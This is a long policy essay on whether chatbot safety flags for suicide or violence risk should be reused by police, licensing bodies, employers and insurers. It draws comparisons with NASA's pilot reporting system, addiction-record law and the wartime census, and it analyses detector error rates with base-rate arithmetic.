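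Safety monitoring has already led to involuntary psychiatric examinations, though the alerts came from school accounts rather than chatbot companies. Many US schools use Gaggle, software that scans pupils' messages and documents for signs of danger. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that its alerts had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations in Polk County, Florida, over four years. Florida law allows the authorities to hold a person for up to 72 hours for an examination. The examination alone is not a formal commitment, which would bar the person from owning guns under federal law. A referral from an AI company could lead to the same kind of examination if the police thought the user was mentally ill and dangerous.

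In immigration, the clearest risk again comes through the criminal courts. A non-citizen can be deported for a stalking conviction, which could follow from a referral like the one in Palm Beach. In 2025, investigators from the Department of Homeland Security, which also enforces immigration law, obtained the first publicly known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. The case concerned child abuse, and there is no sign that the department has used chatbot records to decide who may enter or stay in the country.

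Licensing bodies often ask applicants about arrests and charges. People who sell securities in the United States, for example, must report a felony charge to their industry regulator even if the case has not gone to trial. If a flagged chat leads to an arrest and a felony charge, the regulator learns about the case and can ask for the details, even if nobody discloses the flag.

### Stopping an attack and judging a person

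A message that justifies a police visit may be nearly useless for deciding whether the person who wrote it should be allowed to own a gun or hold a licence. A police officer who receives a referral has to work out whether anyone is in immediate danger. Recent messages are useful evidence for that, even if incomplete, because waiting could be fatal and the officer can check by talking to the person. An official making the gun or licence decision has to predict behaviour over several years, and has time to look for better evidence and hear the person's side.

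The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act deals only with the urgent decision, but the records disclosed under it can last indefinitely. Florida's gun-removal orders show how a law can separate an urgent decision from a longer-term one. A judge can order someone's guns removed immediately without hearing from them first, but must normally hold a full hearing within 14 days. To continue the order, the judge needs clear and convincing evidence. The continued order lasts at most a year, and the police have to prove their case again to extend it.

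Lawmakers could apply the same approach to referrals. They could, for example, require the police to delete an AI company's report after 90 days unless officers had opened a criminal case or obtained a court order, and forbid the police to share it with licensing offices in the meantime. An agency that wanted to make a lasting decision would have to gather its own evidence and show it to the person affected. The rule would protect people whom an officer visited once and found harmless. But if OpenAI had reported the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025 and the police had found no grounds to act, they would have had to delete the report about five months before the shooting.

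## Protective data that was kept to its purpose

A rule that made police delete an AI company's report after 90 days would have precedents. For fifty years, American pilots have reported their own dangerous mistakes under a scheme that keeps the reports out of enforcement by the agency that licenses them. Federal law also limits how the authorities can use addiction treatment records, and some research data, against the people they describe. These schemes are the best evidence for the rules view. The US census shows how a similar promise can fail.

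### Pilots' reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, and everyone on board died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

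The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, first tried to collect such warnings itself. Its 1975 programme received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the reports could not go to the FAA itself. NASA, the US space agency, already employed researchers who studied human error, and it had no power to punish pilots. The FAA agreed to pay for a system that NASA would run, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The FAA also offered pilots some immunity for reporting, so the change of recipient may not fully explain the difference in reporting.

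Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs above her assigned altitude. She describes the mistake on a form with a strip for her name and contact details. NASA can use the strip to call her with questions, then stamps it with the time and returns it to her as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Staff also delete anything in the report that could identify her or anyone else she mentions. NASA passes an urgent hazard on to the FAA only after these details are removed. These steps come from the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

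A federal regulation bars the FAA from using the report, or information derived from it, in enforcement. Because the ban covers derived information, it closes the kind of loophole that Danish police found on Bornholm.

The exceptions are reports about crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with the names left in. It sends crime reports to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA.

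The pilot also gets some protection if the FAA learns of her mistake in another way, such as from radar. The FAA may still find that she broke the rules, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if the mistake was inadvertent, she has no violation from the previous five years, and she sent NASA a report within ten days. This waiver doesn't apply if the case reveals a "lack of qualification or competency". The FAA can still decide that she is unfit to fly, but it has to use evidence it gathered itself. This gives people who hold the justified-reuse view much of what they want, since passengers don't have to fly with an incompetent pilot. The waiver doesn't help pilots who avoid medical care because they fear a diagnosis would ground them.

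NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and now generally gets more than 10,000 a month. It has sent out over 8,150 safety alerts, and the reports contributed to the 1981 rule against non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. Fewer than 20% of the reports enter the system's database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management, and NASA has said the same about reporters' identities.

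### Flight recorders and reports held by airlines

Pilots write to NASA voluntarily, but chatbot users don't choose to be flagged. Airlines' flight-recorder programmes are closer to safety telemetry, because software scans data from routine flights and marks any event outside set limits, such as a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute on approach. Some events are false alarms caused by a damaged sensor or a legitimate manoeuvre, so a team from the airline and the pilots' group reviews each one.

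The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) explains that airlines protect the crew by hiding identifying data when they first process the recording. A "gatekeeper", typically a captain chosen by the pilots' union, can recover the identity for a limited time, and nobody may follow up with a pilot unless the gatekeeper agrees. The FAA receives only statistics that combine many flights.

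Congress told the FAA in 2000 to propose protection for this data. The agency offered to stop using the data for punitive enforcement but wanted to keep using it for "remedial" enforcement. Airlines and pilots' associations replied that this would destroy the programme, and the FAA conceded. Its *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) bars the agency from using data from an approved programme in any enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

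Pilots won that protection because the FAA wanted data that airlines could refuse to provide. Chatbot users have no union to bargain for them, and someone in a crisis can't negotiate terms of service. The rule also binds only the FAA. Pilots depend on the gatekeeper, and on whatever their union has agreed with the airline, for protection from their own employer.

Courts can order airlines to produce records they hold. After a Comair flight crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006, plaintiffs asked for reports employees had filed under another voluntary scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program. Comair argued that without a legal privilege the programme would "wither and die". In February 2008 a federal court ordered the airline to produce the reports under a confidentiality order. It reasoned that the statute keeps such information from the general public, not from litigants, according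 to Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008). Comair handed over the reports the following month, AIN (2008) reported.

The programme didn't decline, and US airlines still run such schemes. Pilots may care more about keeping their licences than about what a jury hears in a case against their employer. But the ruling shows the advantage of NASA's method, since no court can obtain a name from NASA once NASA has sent it back.

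The FAA is still adding protections of the weaker kind. In October 2026 it issued an order shielding companies' safety information from public records requests when they share it through a government–industry partnership (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The order doesn't cover information about possible crimes, falsification, reckless conduct or substance abuse. If courts follow the Comair reasoning, it won't keep the information from litigants either.

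### Addiction treatment records

Someone who tells a clinic about using heroin is admitting to a crime. Since the early 1970s, federal law has protected the records of addiction programmes that the government runs, regulates or supports. Lawyers call the rules "Part 2", after their place in the federal regulations. A clinic needs the patient's name for treatment, so it can't return the name as NASA does, and Part 2 relies entirely on legal limits.

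Under those limits, no federal, state or local authority may use the record against the patient in any proceeding without the patient's consent or a court order. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 290dd–2* bars courts from admitting it as evidence, agencies from taking it into account, and police from using it to investigate or to apply for a warrant. A nursing board therefore could not consider a nurse's treatment record when deciding her case, even if it had received the record.

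A judge can authorise disclosure for good cause, such as averting a substantial risk of death or serious injury, but must weigh the need against the harm to the patient and to treatment services. Clinics may also disclose records in a medical emergency, for research and audits that don't identify patients in their reports, and to report suspected child abuse. The ban doesn't apply when the military exchanges records internally or with the veterans' health service.

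Congress strengthened the ban in 2020. The authorities were already barred from using treatment records to bring criminal charges against a patient or investigate them, and Congress extended the ban to civil and administrative proceedings. It also prohibited discrimination in hiring, firing, housing and public benefits based on a disclosed record, even one disclosed by accident. A similar clause for safety flags would fill the gap that disability law leaves for information an employer never asked for. It would also need to mention life insurance, which the list in Part 2 omits.

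In the same law, Congress let treatment records move more freely within the health system. The federal health department, HHS, put most of these changes into effect with a rule in 2024. A patient can now sign one consent for all future treatment, payment and healthcare operations, and the hospitals and insurers that receive the records may pass them on as HIPAA allows. The ban on using the records against the patient still applies, and consent to use them in legal proceedings must be separate from any other consent.

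This is a reasonable trade for patients, whose doctors may need to know about an addiction before prescribing opioids. But the rule doesn't require anyone to store these records separately. A clerk answering a routine request years later could easily miss that three pages in a thick file have stronger protection than the rest.

It's also hard to tell how well Part 2 has worked. Until recently a violation could lead only to criminal penalties. HHS opened the first civil enforcement programme for these records on 16 February 2026 and began taking patients' complaints the same day. There were no well-known scandals before then, but that may be partly because no regulator was looking for them.

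### Research data and its few court tests

Researchers who study drug use also need people to admit to crimes. Since the 1970s, US health agencies have issued Certificates of Confidentiality, which let researchers refuse demands for data that identifies a participant. The data is inadmissible as evidence unless the participant agrees (Bloomberg Law, *NIH Privacy Certificates Shield Reproductive Research Post-Roe*, 2022). A 2016 law made the protection permanent and extended it to copies of the data. The National Institutes of Health now grants it automatically with research funding.

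The best-known court test of an early form of the Certificate came in New York in 1973. A witness to a killing thought she had seen the killer in the waiting room of a methadone clinic. Prosecutors demanded photographs of patients who fitted the description, and the clinic's director, Robert Newman, refused. Congress had by then allowed judges to order disclosure of ordinary treatment records, but the state's highest court sided with Newman, holding that this didn't override the stronger protection the early Certificate gave him.

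Later cases have settled less. In 2006 a North Carolina appeals court denied a criminal defendant a witness's research records because they weren't important enough to the defence, and it didn't decide how strong the Certificate's protection was. *Certificates of Confidentiality*, a legal study based on reported and unreported cases and interviews with lawyers, calls the evidence on the strength of that protection "scant".

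The question became more urgent in 2022, when the US Supreme Court's Dobbs decision let states ban abortion and so put participants in reproductive research at legal risk. Legal experts told Bloomberg Law that a Certificate adds protection but doesn't guarantee it. *Certificates of Confidentiality* (2024) argues that Congress's power over interstate commerce gave it the authority to create Certificates. That should reassure researchers somewhat, though a challenge by a state prosecutor would be a better test of the protection.

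### The census in wartime

Before the 1940 census, President Franklin Roosevelt assured Americans that their answers would not be used to harm them. The law required the Census Bureau to keep individual answers confidential. In March 1942, three months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let other government agencies obtain census data for the war effort.

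The bureau had already begun helping the army find Japanese Americans on the West Coast by supplying counts for areas as small as a city block. These tables contained no names, but they showed the army where to look. The government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them US citizens, into camps. In August 1943 the bureau also gave the Treasury Department, which ran the Secret Service, the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. It took about a week to fulfil the department's request.

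Officials could legally hand over those names because Congress had changed the law. People who hold the rules view can reply that the exception lapsed in 1947 and that current law again forbids such sharing. But the people on the list had answered the census under the earlier promise, and the bureau still had their names when the law changed. Restoring the protection later didn't help them. By contrast, even if Congress repealed the protection for pilots tomorrow, the FAA couldn't learn who wrote most of NASA's 2.3 million reports.

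The census also shows why a law has to cover copies. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could demand a company's own copies of its census returns, even though the Census Bureau's copies were confidential. Congress made the companies' copies confidential too the next year. Similarly, a law that sealed only an AI company's flags would not protect the notice on a parent's or trusted contact's phone.

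### Breaches that nobody noticed

The 1943 disclosure became public only in 2007, when the researchers William Seltzer and Margo Anderson reported it. Someone may have misused pilots' reports too, and the proof may still be in an archive. The FAA and NASA say this has never happened, but both want pilots to keep reporting.

If the FAA misused a report by citing it in a case against a pilot, she would see the evidence and could appeal with the help of a lawyer or her union. A tip would be much harder to detect. An official at NASA might tell an FAA inspector whom to watch, and the inspector could then build a case from radar data without mentioning the report.

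Suppose only one breach in a hundred ever became public. If there had been 300 breaches since 1976, we would expect to have heard of three, and the chance of hearing of none would be about 5%. On that assumption, the clean record is hard to reconcile with many more than 300 breaches, or about one for every 7,700 reports. The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, and a lower one would allow more breaches. But NASA's procedure also limits the opportunity for a breach, because the reporter's name can leak only before the strip goes back. Clinics and census offices hold names for years, so a clean record there is weaker evidence.

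These schemes are also a biased sample, because they are well known partly for having lasted. Singapore's TraceTogether began with an equally sincere promise and would have looked just as good in its first months.

### What the lasting schemes have in common

| Scheme | Who holds the record | When the name comes off | Who may not use it against the person | Exclusion from evidence | Main exceptions |
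|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to NASA | NASA, which can't punish pilots | Soon after NASA receives the report | The FAA | In FAA enforcement only | Crimes, accidents |
| Flight-recorder data | The airline, with a gatekeeper from the pilots' side | At first processing, though recoverable for a time | The FAA | In FAA enforcement only | Criminal or deliberate acts |
| Treatment records | The clinic, and others with consent | It stays on | Courts, agencies, police, employers, landlords | Yes | Consent, court order, medical emergency, child abuse reports |
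| Research under a Certificate | The researcher | No fixed time | Courts and government agencies in legal proceedings | Yes | Consent, some reporting laws |

No scheme has every feature in full. The two aviation schemes remove names early, so they can manage with a narrow ban. The treatment and research schemes may have to keep names, so they need a broad ban that covers use as evidence in court. The weakest scheme would be one that kept names for years under a narrow ban.

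Another advantage of the aviation schemes, not shown in the table, is that the FAA has a selfish reason to keep its word. It loses valuable information if pilots stop trusting it, while an insurer loses almost nothing if people stop confiding in chatbots.

### Chatbot monitoring compared

Unlike NASA, an AI company is not an independent holder of the data, because it also flags the user, bans the account, decides whether to call the police, and may later need the same records to defend itself in court. The data is somewhat better separated from fitness judgments, since the company doesn't usually employ or insure the people it flags. Workplace accounts lack that separation because the employer can search the conversations. They resemble the FAA's own 1975 programme, except that employees may not realise their employer can see what they write.

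Removing names early would be difficult but partly possible. A company needs to know who the user is while it arranges help, just as NASA needs the strip until it has asked its questions. Afterwards, the company could cut the link to the account and keep the text to improve its detector. Anthropic's published retention periods don't commit it to cutting that link before they expire. Early removal is harder when a company has to enforce a ban or spot a pattern over several weeks, because it needs some way to recognise the user. Scale is also an obstacle, because NASA's analysts screen each report by hand, at around 10,000 a month, whereas OpenAI's estimates imply that far more users than that show signs of suicidal planning every week.

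No general US law prohibits employers or insurers from using a safety flag, though several laws cover part of the problem. Lawmakers could borrow the clause in Part 2 that prohibits discrimination based on leaked records. A similar clause for safety flags would bind anyone who received one, no matter how they got it.

Flags have no general protection from use as evidence either, and Arizona's attempt to create a privilege failed. Part 2 is a better model than a privilege because it bars use of the record *against the patient*. A law worded that way would keep a mother's suicide flag out of her custody case, but a bereaved family could still use the flags to prove what an AI company knew. That would address much of Robbins's worry that companies would use a privilege to protect themselves.

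Chatbot monitoring differs most from NASA's system in its exceptions. NASA has two, which a pilot can read before she reports anything. OpenAI and Anthropic may report a user on much looser grounds. But even exceptions as narrow as NASA's would not have protected the woman in Lee County, because NASA passes on reports of crimes with the name attached and prosecutors treat her messages as a crime. A chatbot scheme copied from aviation would mainly protect people flagged for suicide risk or delusions. People flagged for violence would be protected only if their messages didn't suggest a crime, and someone at the company would have to decide that before removing the name.

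## Whether a safety flag says anything about fitness

The FAA can still ground an incompetent pilot, but it has to gather its own evidence of incompetence. An employer or insurer that relied on a safety flag would be using evidence someone else collected for a different purpose. It would have to infer that the flagged person was in distress or dangerous, and then that this makes them unfit for the job or a bad risk for the policy. The first inference is often wrong because people at risk are rare among a chatbot's users, and the second usually has even less evidence to support it.

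### How many flags are right

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week show explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. If the same share of a million chatbot users is at risk of suicide, 1,500 are at risk and 998,500 are not. A detector that catches 90% of those at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so only about 12% of its flags would be right.

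A detector with a 1% error rate can produce more false flags than correct ones, because the 1% applies to a group more than 600 times larger than the group at risk. Many people would expect such a detector to be right about 99% of the time. If the rate of false flags falls to 0.1%, the detector wrongly flags about 1,000 people, and 57% of its flags are right. Catching more of the real cases helps much less. If a detector missed nobody but still wrongly flagged 1% of the others, 13% of its flags would be right.

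The 90%, 1% and 0.1% are assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on the last two.

### Measured error rates

Verily, a health technology company, has built a filter to detect mental health crises. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Verily, tested it in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*. They used 1,800 messages written by language models, half of them about crises such as suicide, psychosis and abuse. The filter caught 99.0% of the crises and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the harmless messages, which were easy to tell apart from a crisis because they were about things like appointments and insurance bills. On 794 messages that people had written about mental health, it caught 98.2% of the crises but wrongly flagged 14.1% of the rest.

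The same study tested the moderation tool OpenAI offers to software developers. On the simulated messages, it caught 41.9% of the crises and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless messages. It missed some crises partly because OpenAI hadn't designed it for every type in the set. On the human-written messages, it caught 88.2% of the crises and wrongly flagged 10.1% of the harmless messages. ChatGPT's own monitoring may perform differently.

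*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Four of the six researchers work for Ash's maker. Clinicians who didn't know what the software had flagged read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model judging the conversations had flagged 11, including all six, so 55% of its flags were right. With only 11 flags, the true share could plausibly be from about a quarter to four-fifths.

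Ash's judge did much better than the 12% in the first calculation, mainly because Ash's users talk about suicide and self-harm more often. The clinicians found such talk in 1% of conversations, nearly seven times the 0.15% assumed for a general chatbot. The table applies each set of error rates to the same million general users, 1,500 of them at risk.

| Detector and test | Real cases caught | Others wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
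|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed, looser | 90% | 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Assumed, stricter | 90% | 0.1% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| Verily, simulated messages | 99.0% | 0.8% | 1,485 | about 8,000 | 16% |
| Verily, human-written messages | 98.2% | 14.1% | 1,473 | about 141,000 | 1% |
| OpenAI's tool, simulated messages | 41.9% | 0.1% | about 630 | about 1,000 | 39% |
| OpenAI's tool, human-written messages | 88.2% | 10.1% | 1,323 | about 101,000 | 1% |
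| Ash's judge, real conversations | 100% | 0.8% | 1,500 | about 8,400 | 15% |

The two 1% results are probably too low, since most chatbot conversations are about things like recipes and code, which software is less likely to mistake for a crisis. The 39% may be too high, because it comes from a single wrong flag among 900 harmless messages, and the study's margin of error allows a false-flag rate six times as high. At that rate, fewer than 10% of the tool's flags would be right.

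These tests also scored single messages or conversations, whereas an employer would want to know about a person. If the software wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, someone who sends a chatbot 50 harmless messages a week has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag that week. In practice, the errors would cluster on people who write crime fiction or work in suicide prevention, so some users would get many false flags and most would get none.

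The share of flags that are wrong also depends on the threshold. Stamatis and colleagues ran the judge four times on each conversation. In September 2025 they sent clinicians every conversation that the judge had flagged at least once and Ash's regular safety classifier had missed. The clinicians found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 231 of these 276. In December the researchers required three flags out of four, and 33 of 68 were false alarms. A company that wants to help people has good reason to choose the looser setting, because an unnecessary hotline number does a user very little harm, but an employer who obtained the flags would get the false alarms as well.

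### What a score leaves out

An employer who saw "0.93" beside an applicant's name might take it for a 93% chance of suicide. The number would normally measure something much narrower, such as how strongly the software associates a message with self-harm. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) checked whether such scores at least track severity. A psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide into four levels, from a passing mention of the subject to an actual or imminent attempt. OpenAI's moderation tool separated the lower two levels from the upper two fairly well, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.40 when it had to tell all four levels apart, and it put too many posts in the most severe level.

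Krishnan and colleagues raised the four-level score to 0.56 by giving a general language model the psychiatrist's written definitions of each level. The same psychiatrist wrote the definitions and rated the posts, so the improvement may partly reflect one clinician's way of judging. Even so, companies could apparently make their scores more informative without much new technology, though they would still have little basis for telling an outsider how ill someone was.

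Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found a less predictable kind of error. They gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 14 written cases of people with suicidal thoughts, each in 16 versions. A banner with a crisis line appeared in only four of the 14 cases. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 versions that described only his symptoms and in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results. It also appeared more reliably for people who had no method in mind than for people who did. The researchers could see only the banner, so OpenAI's software may have flagged some of these cases without displaying it.

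Passive suicidal thoughts, such as wishing not to wake up, are harder to detect than an explicit plan. *Evaluating a Consumer LLM for Suicide Risk Response Calibration* (Keskin, Park and Bozkurt, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 60 clinical cases at three levels of risk. Gemini's responses generally became more urgent as the risk rose, but it missed suicidal thoughts implied in one ambiguous case.

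One missed case is weak evidence, but larger evaluations support the same conclusion. In simulated conversations with users developing psychosis, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) reports an average safety-intervention score of 1.55 when users hinted at danger and 2.89 when they were explicit. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) describes models as generally reliable with explicit disclosures and weak with indirect ones. According to the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, newer chatbots respond much better than older ones to direct statements from simulated teenagers, though other tests still found serious failures. Another review, *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, found that 21 of 27 studies reported inadequate crisis detection. Some of the studies were very small, and the count is not a failure rate.

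Most of these researchers judged the chatbot's reply, which may differ from what a separate classifier records. But if classifiers have the same weakness, the lack of a flag is also poor evidence that someone is well. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) cites an older clinical finding that 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations. An employer that screened applicants by their flags would tend to favor people who hide their distress over those who speak openly about it.

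### Fifty years of predicting suicide

Recognising that someone has written about suicide is easier than predicting what they will do, and a fitness judgment depends on the prediction. Psychiatrists have been trying to make that prediction with checklists and scales for about 50 years, with results so poor that many clinical guidelines advise against using these tools. Machine learning and electronic health records then revived hope that software could do better.

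In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (2025), Spittal, Guo and colleagues pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms flagged as high risk between 45% and 82% of the people who later died by suicide or went to hospital for self-harm, and classified 91% to 95% of the others as low risk. Between 6% and 17% of the people labelled high risk had either outcome. Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms were no better than older risk scales, and too inaccurate even for deciding which patients should get help first.

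In their worked example, a "high risk" label is ten times as common among people who later die by suicide as among people who don't. How often the label is right depends heavily on the population. About 2% of patients who have left hospital after self-harm die by suicide within a year, and the label would be right for 17% of those who received it. In the general population, the yearly rate is about 0.01%, and the label would be right for one in 1,000 of those who received it.

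Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful. They reviewed 167 statistical models. Researchers had tested only 8% of these on data from outside the original study, but five of those tested performed well. They point out that England's health guidance body, NICE, based its advice against such tools partly on a review that included only two studies. They argue that clinicians have to decide who gets scarce treatment, and that a good model may be fairer than unaided judgment.

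Both reviews cover models that mostly used health records. A long conversation with a chatbot might contain information that a hospital file lacks, so flags could predict better than those models. But none of the chatbot studies described above followed users to see what happened to them. They compared flags with a clinician's reading of the text, which is a much easier test than predicting what happens to users.

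### From distress to unfitness

Even if every correct flag identified a person at risk of suicide, a bus company would still need to know whether that person would endanger passengers. Suppose that 2% of the people at risk would do so in the next year if they drove a bus. This figure is invented and probably too high. It would mean that 27 of the 1,350 correctly flagged people in the first calculation would endanger passengers. The detector flagged 11,335 people in total, so a company that rejected all of them would turn away about 420 people for each dangerous driver it avoided. With the stricter detector, it would turn away 87.

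Surveys of airline pilots offer some evidence that distress and unfitness are different things. In *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, an anonymous online survey of 1,220 pilots, 33 reported suicidal thoughts in the previous year. If that 2.7% is roughly typical, thousands of airline pilots worldwide have such thoughts each year, while deliberate crashes of airliners are years apart. The survey doesn't show that all 33 flew well, and some may not have flown during their worst weeks. But a rule that treated suicidal thoughts as proof of unfitness would be wrong about nearly all of these pilots.

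A safety flag is even further removed from fitness as a parent. A family court has to consider how a parent cares for a child, and a mother who tells a chatbot she can't go on may have taken her children to school on time every day that week. Telling the chatbot may also have made her safer than a father who has told nobody. Her messages could justify asking how she is coping and whether she has help, but the answers have to come from elsewhere.

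Insurance is different because an insurer doesn't have to be right about individuals. If flagged customers had a yearly suicide risk of 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the expected cost of suicide claims on a $500,000 life policy would be $500 a year instead of $50. An insurer could profit from that information even though 999 in every 1,000 flagged customers would not die by suicide that year. This is the best case for treating a flag as informative, and it is stronger than any employer's.

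However, nobody has shown that flagged users' risk is that much higher, or how much higher it is several years after the flag. To find out, an insurer would have to match flags to death records, which would be a secondary use of the data. At the error rates measured so far, most of the customers who paid the higher premium would have been flagged by mistake and never at risk.

Flags for violence could be more relevant to fitness in some cases. If an employee wrote last week that he would stab a named colleague, the message is good evidence that the two shouldn't share a shift, however accurate the software is in general. But the evidence is the message's wording and date, not the flag. Nelson and colleagues included 100 simulated messages about violence towards others, which can test whether a filter recognises such a message but not whether the writer will act on it.

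### Using a flag to prompt an assessment

People who hold the justified-reuse view can accept all of this and reply that nobody should be rejected because of a flag. The flag would only prompt a proper assessment, and a doctor would decide. Much of medicine works this way. For example, a patient with a positive screening test for cancer has a biopsy before any chemotherapy.

The reply can be tested on the same bus company. Suppose a doctor's assessment fails 80% of dangerous drivers and 5% of safe ones. Both figures are invented, and they may be generous, since Nelson and colleagues cite research in which clinicians detected psychiatric crises only slightly better than chance. If the doctor assessed all 11,335 flagged people, about 22 of the 27 dangerous drivers would fail, along with about 565 safe ones. Fewer than 4% of the people who failed would be dangerous. Like the software, the doctor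 would mostly pick out safe drivers, because dangerous ones are still rare in the flagged group.

Human review of the conversations would help a lot. If reviewers discarded every false flag before any assessment, only 1,350 people would need one. About 22 dangerous drivers and 66 safe ones would then fail, so a quarter of the failures would be correct. Some people would accept those numbers for a job in which one person can kill many others. In the Ash study, clinicians agreed in 97% of cases on whether a conversation contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so reviewers may be able to judge the text itself this well.

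The remaining 1,262 people would pass, but the assessment would still do them some harm. An employer that orders an assessment already knows that something was flagged. According to *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots* (Minoretti, 2025), a US pilot who starts an approved antidepressant has to show six months of stability on a constant dose before the FAA will begin its review, and usually can't fly in the meantime. A bus driver on unpaid suspension might lose a home in that time. Medicine can tolerate so many false alarms because in a hospital they generally bring a patient more care.

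Spittal and colleagues recommend that hospitals assess the needs of every patient who has harmed themselves, without sorting them by risk score. The equivalent for dangerous jobs would be a regular medical examination for everyone who does them, as airline pilots already have. Employers would then have less need for chatbot flags, and people who had confided in a chatbot would face the same examination as people who hadn't. US disability law similarly requires an employer who calls someone a direct threat to assess that individual's present ability. But medical examinations rely on people telling the truth about their symptoms.

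### Pilots who avoid doctors

Pilots can lose their income if a doctor finds a disqualifying condition, so many avoid doctors. In a survey of 3,765 US pilots that Minoretti describes, 56.1% said they had avoided health care because they feared losing their medical certificate. For the same reason, 26.8% had withheld or misrepresented information on health questionnaires. The survey also found that 45.7% had sought informal care, which leaves no official record.

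The sample came from an open internet survey for anyone certified to fly in the United States, according to *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour*. It was therefore not random, and pilots with a grievance about the medical rules may have been more likely to answer. The survey also covered health care in general, not just mental health. But a separate Canadian survey of 1,405 pilots found nearly the same rate of avoidance, 55%. Among US military pilots, 72% had avoided care and 42.5% had withheld information at a medical screening, according to *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots*. The high rate of avoidance is therefore unlikely to be due only to who chose to answer.

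The French survey suggests that fear of the consequences deters pilots from disclosing symptoms more than embarrassment does. In the survey, 28.3% of pilots did not want to tell their aviation doctor about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate, while 54.0% said they would report them if a procedure guaranteed that their careers would not suffer. Answers to a hypothetical question are a weak guide to behaviour, and no regulator could give that guarantee to a pilot who was dangerous.

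The Germanwings crash is the main argument on the other side. In March 2015 the co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain. France's accident investigators found that two weeks before the crash, a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for possible psychosis. The co-pilot hid this from the airline, and none of the doctors who treated him told the authorities. German prosecutors said that in the days before the crash he had searched on a tablet for suicide methods and cockpit door security. Someone who asked a chatbot about these things today might well trigger a flag, and a warning to the airline could save everyone else on board.

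Less dramatic cases also support disclosure. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* estimates that pilots' unreported health problems were related to 5% of fatal accidents in US general aviation (mostly private flying) in 2015, and that the true figure is probably higher. Many countries require doctors to report unfit pilots to the authorities.

But the Germanwings co-pilot probably hid his illness partly because he was afraid of losing his licence. Requiring doctors to report pilots would have stopped him only if he had still gone to see them. The investigators recognised this, and besides clearer rules on reporting, they recommended peer support and measures to reduce the financial damage to pilots who lose their licence on medical grounds. These surveys can't show whether stricter reporting would prevent more crashes than it caused, because they count pilots who avoided care, not the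 accidents that resulted. But they show that any estimate of the benefits has to account for the pilots who would stop seeking help.

The Germanwings case justifies using a safety flag to send an urgent warning about someone who can kill many people at once and has given specific signs of planning to. Most other people could do far less harm to others, but the deterrent effect could be just as large.

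### What chatbot users fear and what they hide

Some chatbot users already worry about the kinds of reuse that pilots face. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 US adults in August and September 2024 who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least monthly. Thirteen named unwanted sharing of their chats with employers, insurers or other third parties as a main concern. One feared that her problems might be stored and "hurt me later – especially for job applications." Seven wrongly believed that health privacy law such as HIPAA protected their conversations, so some users may have been less worried than they should have been.

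Ten of the 21 had withheld or disguised details, or taken technical precautions. One left out anything that could identify her. Another asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a 65-year-old woman in a book. That is a clever way to get advice privately, but classifiers have trouble with it, because one that ignores fiction to avoid flagging novelists will miss her.

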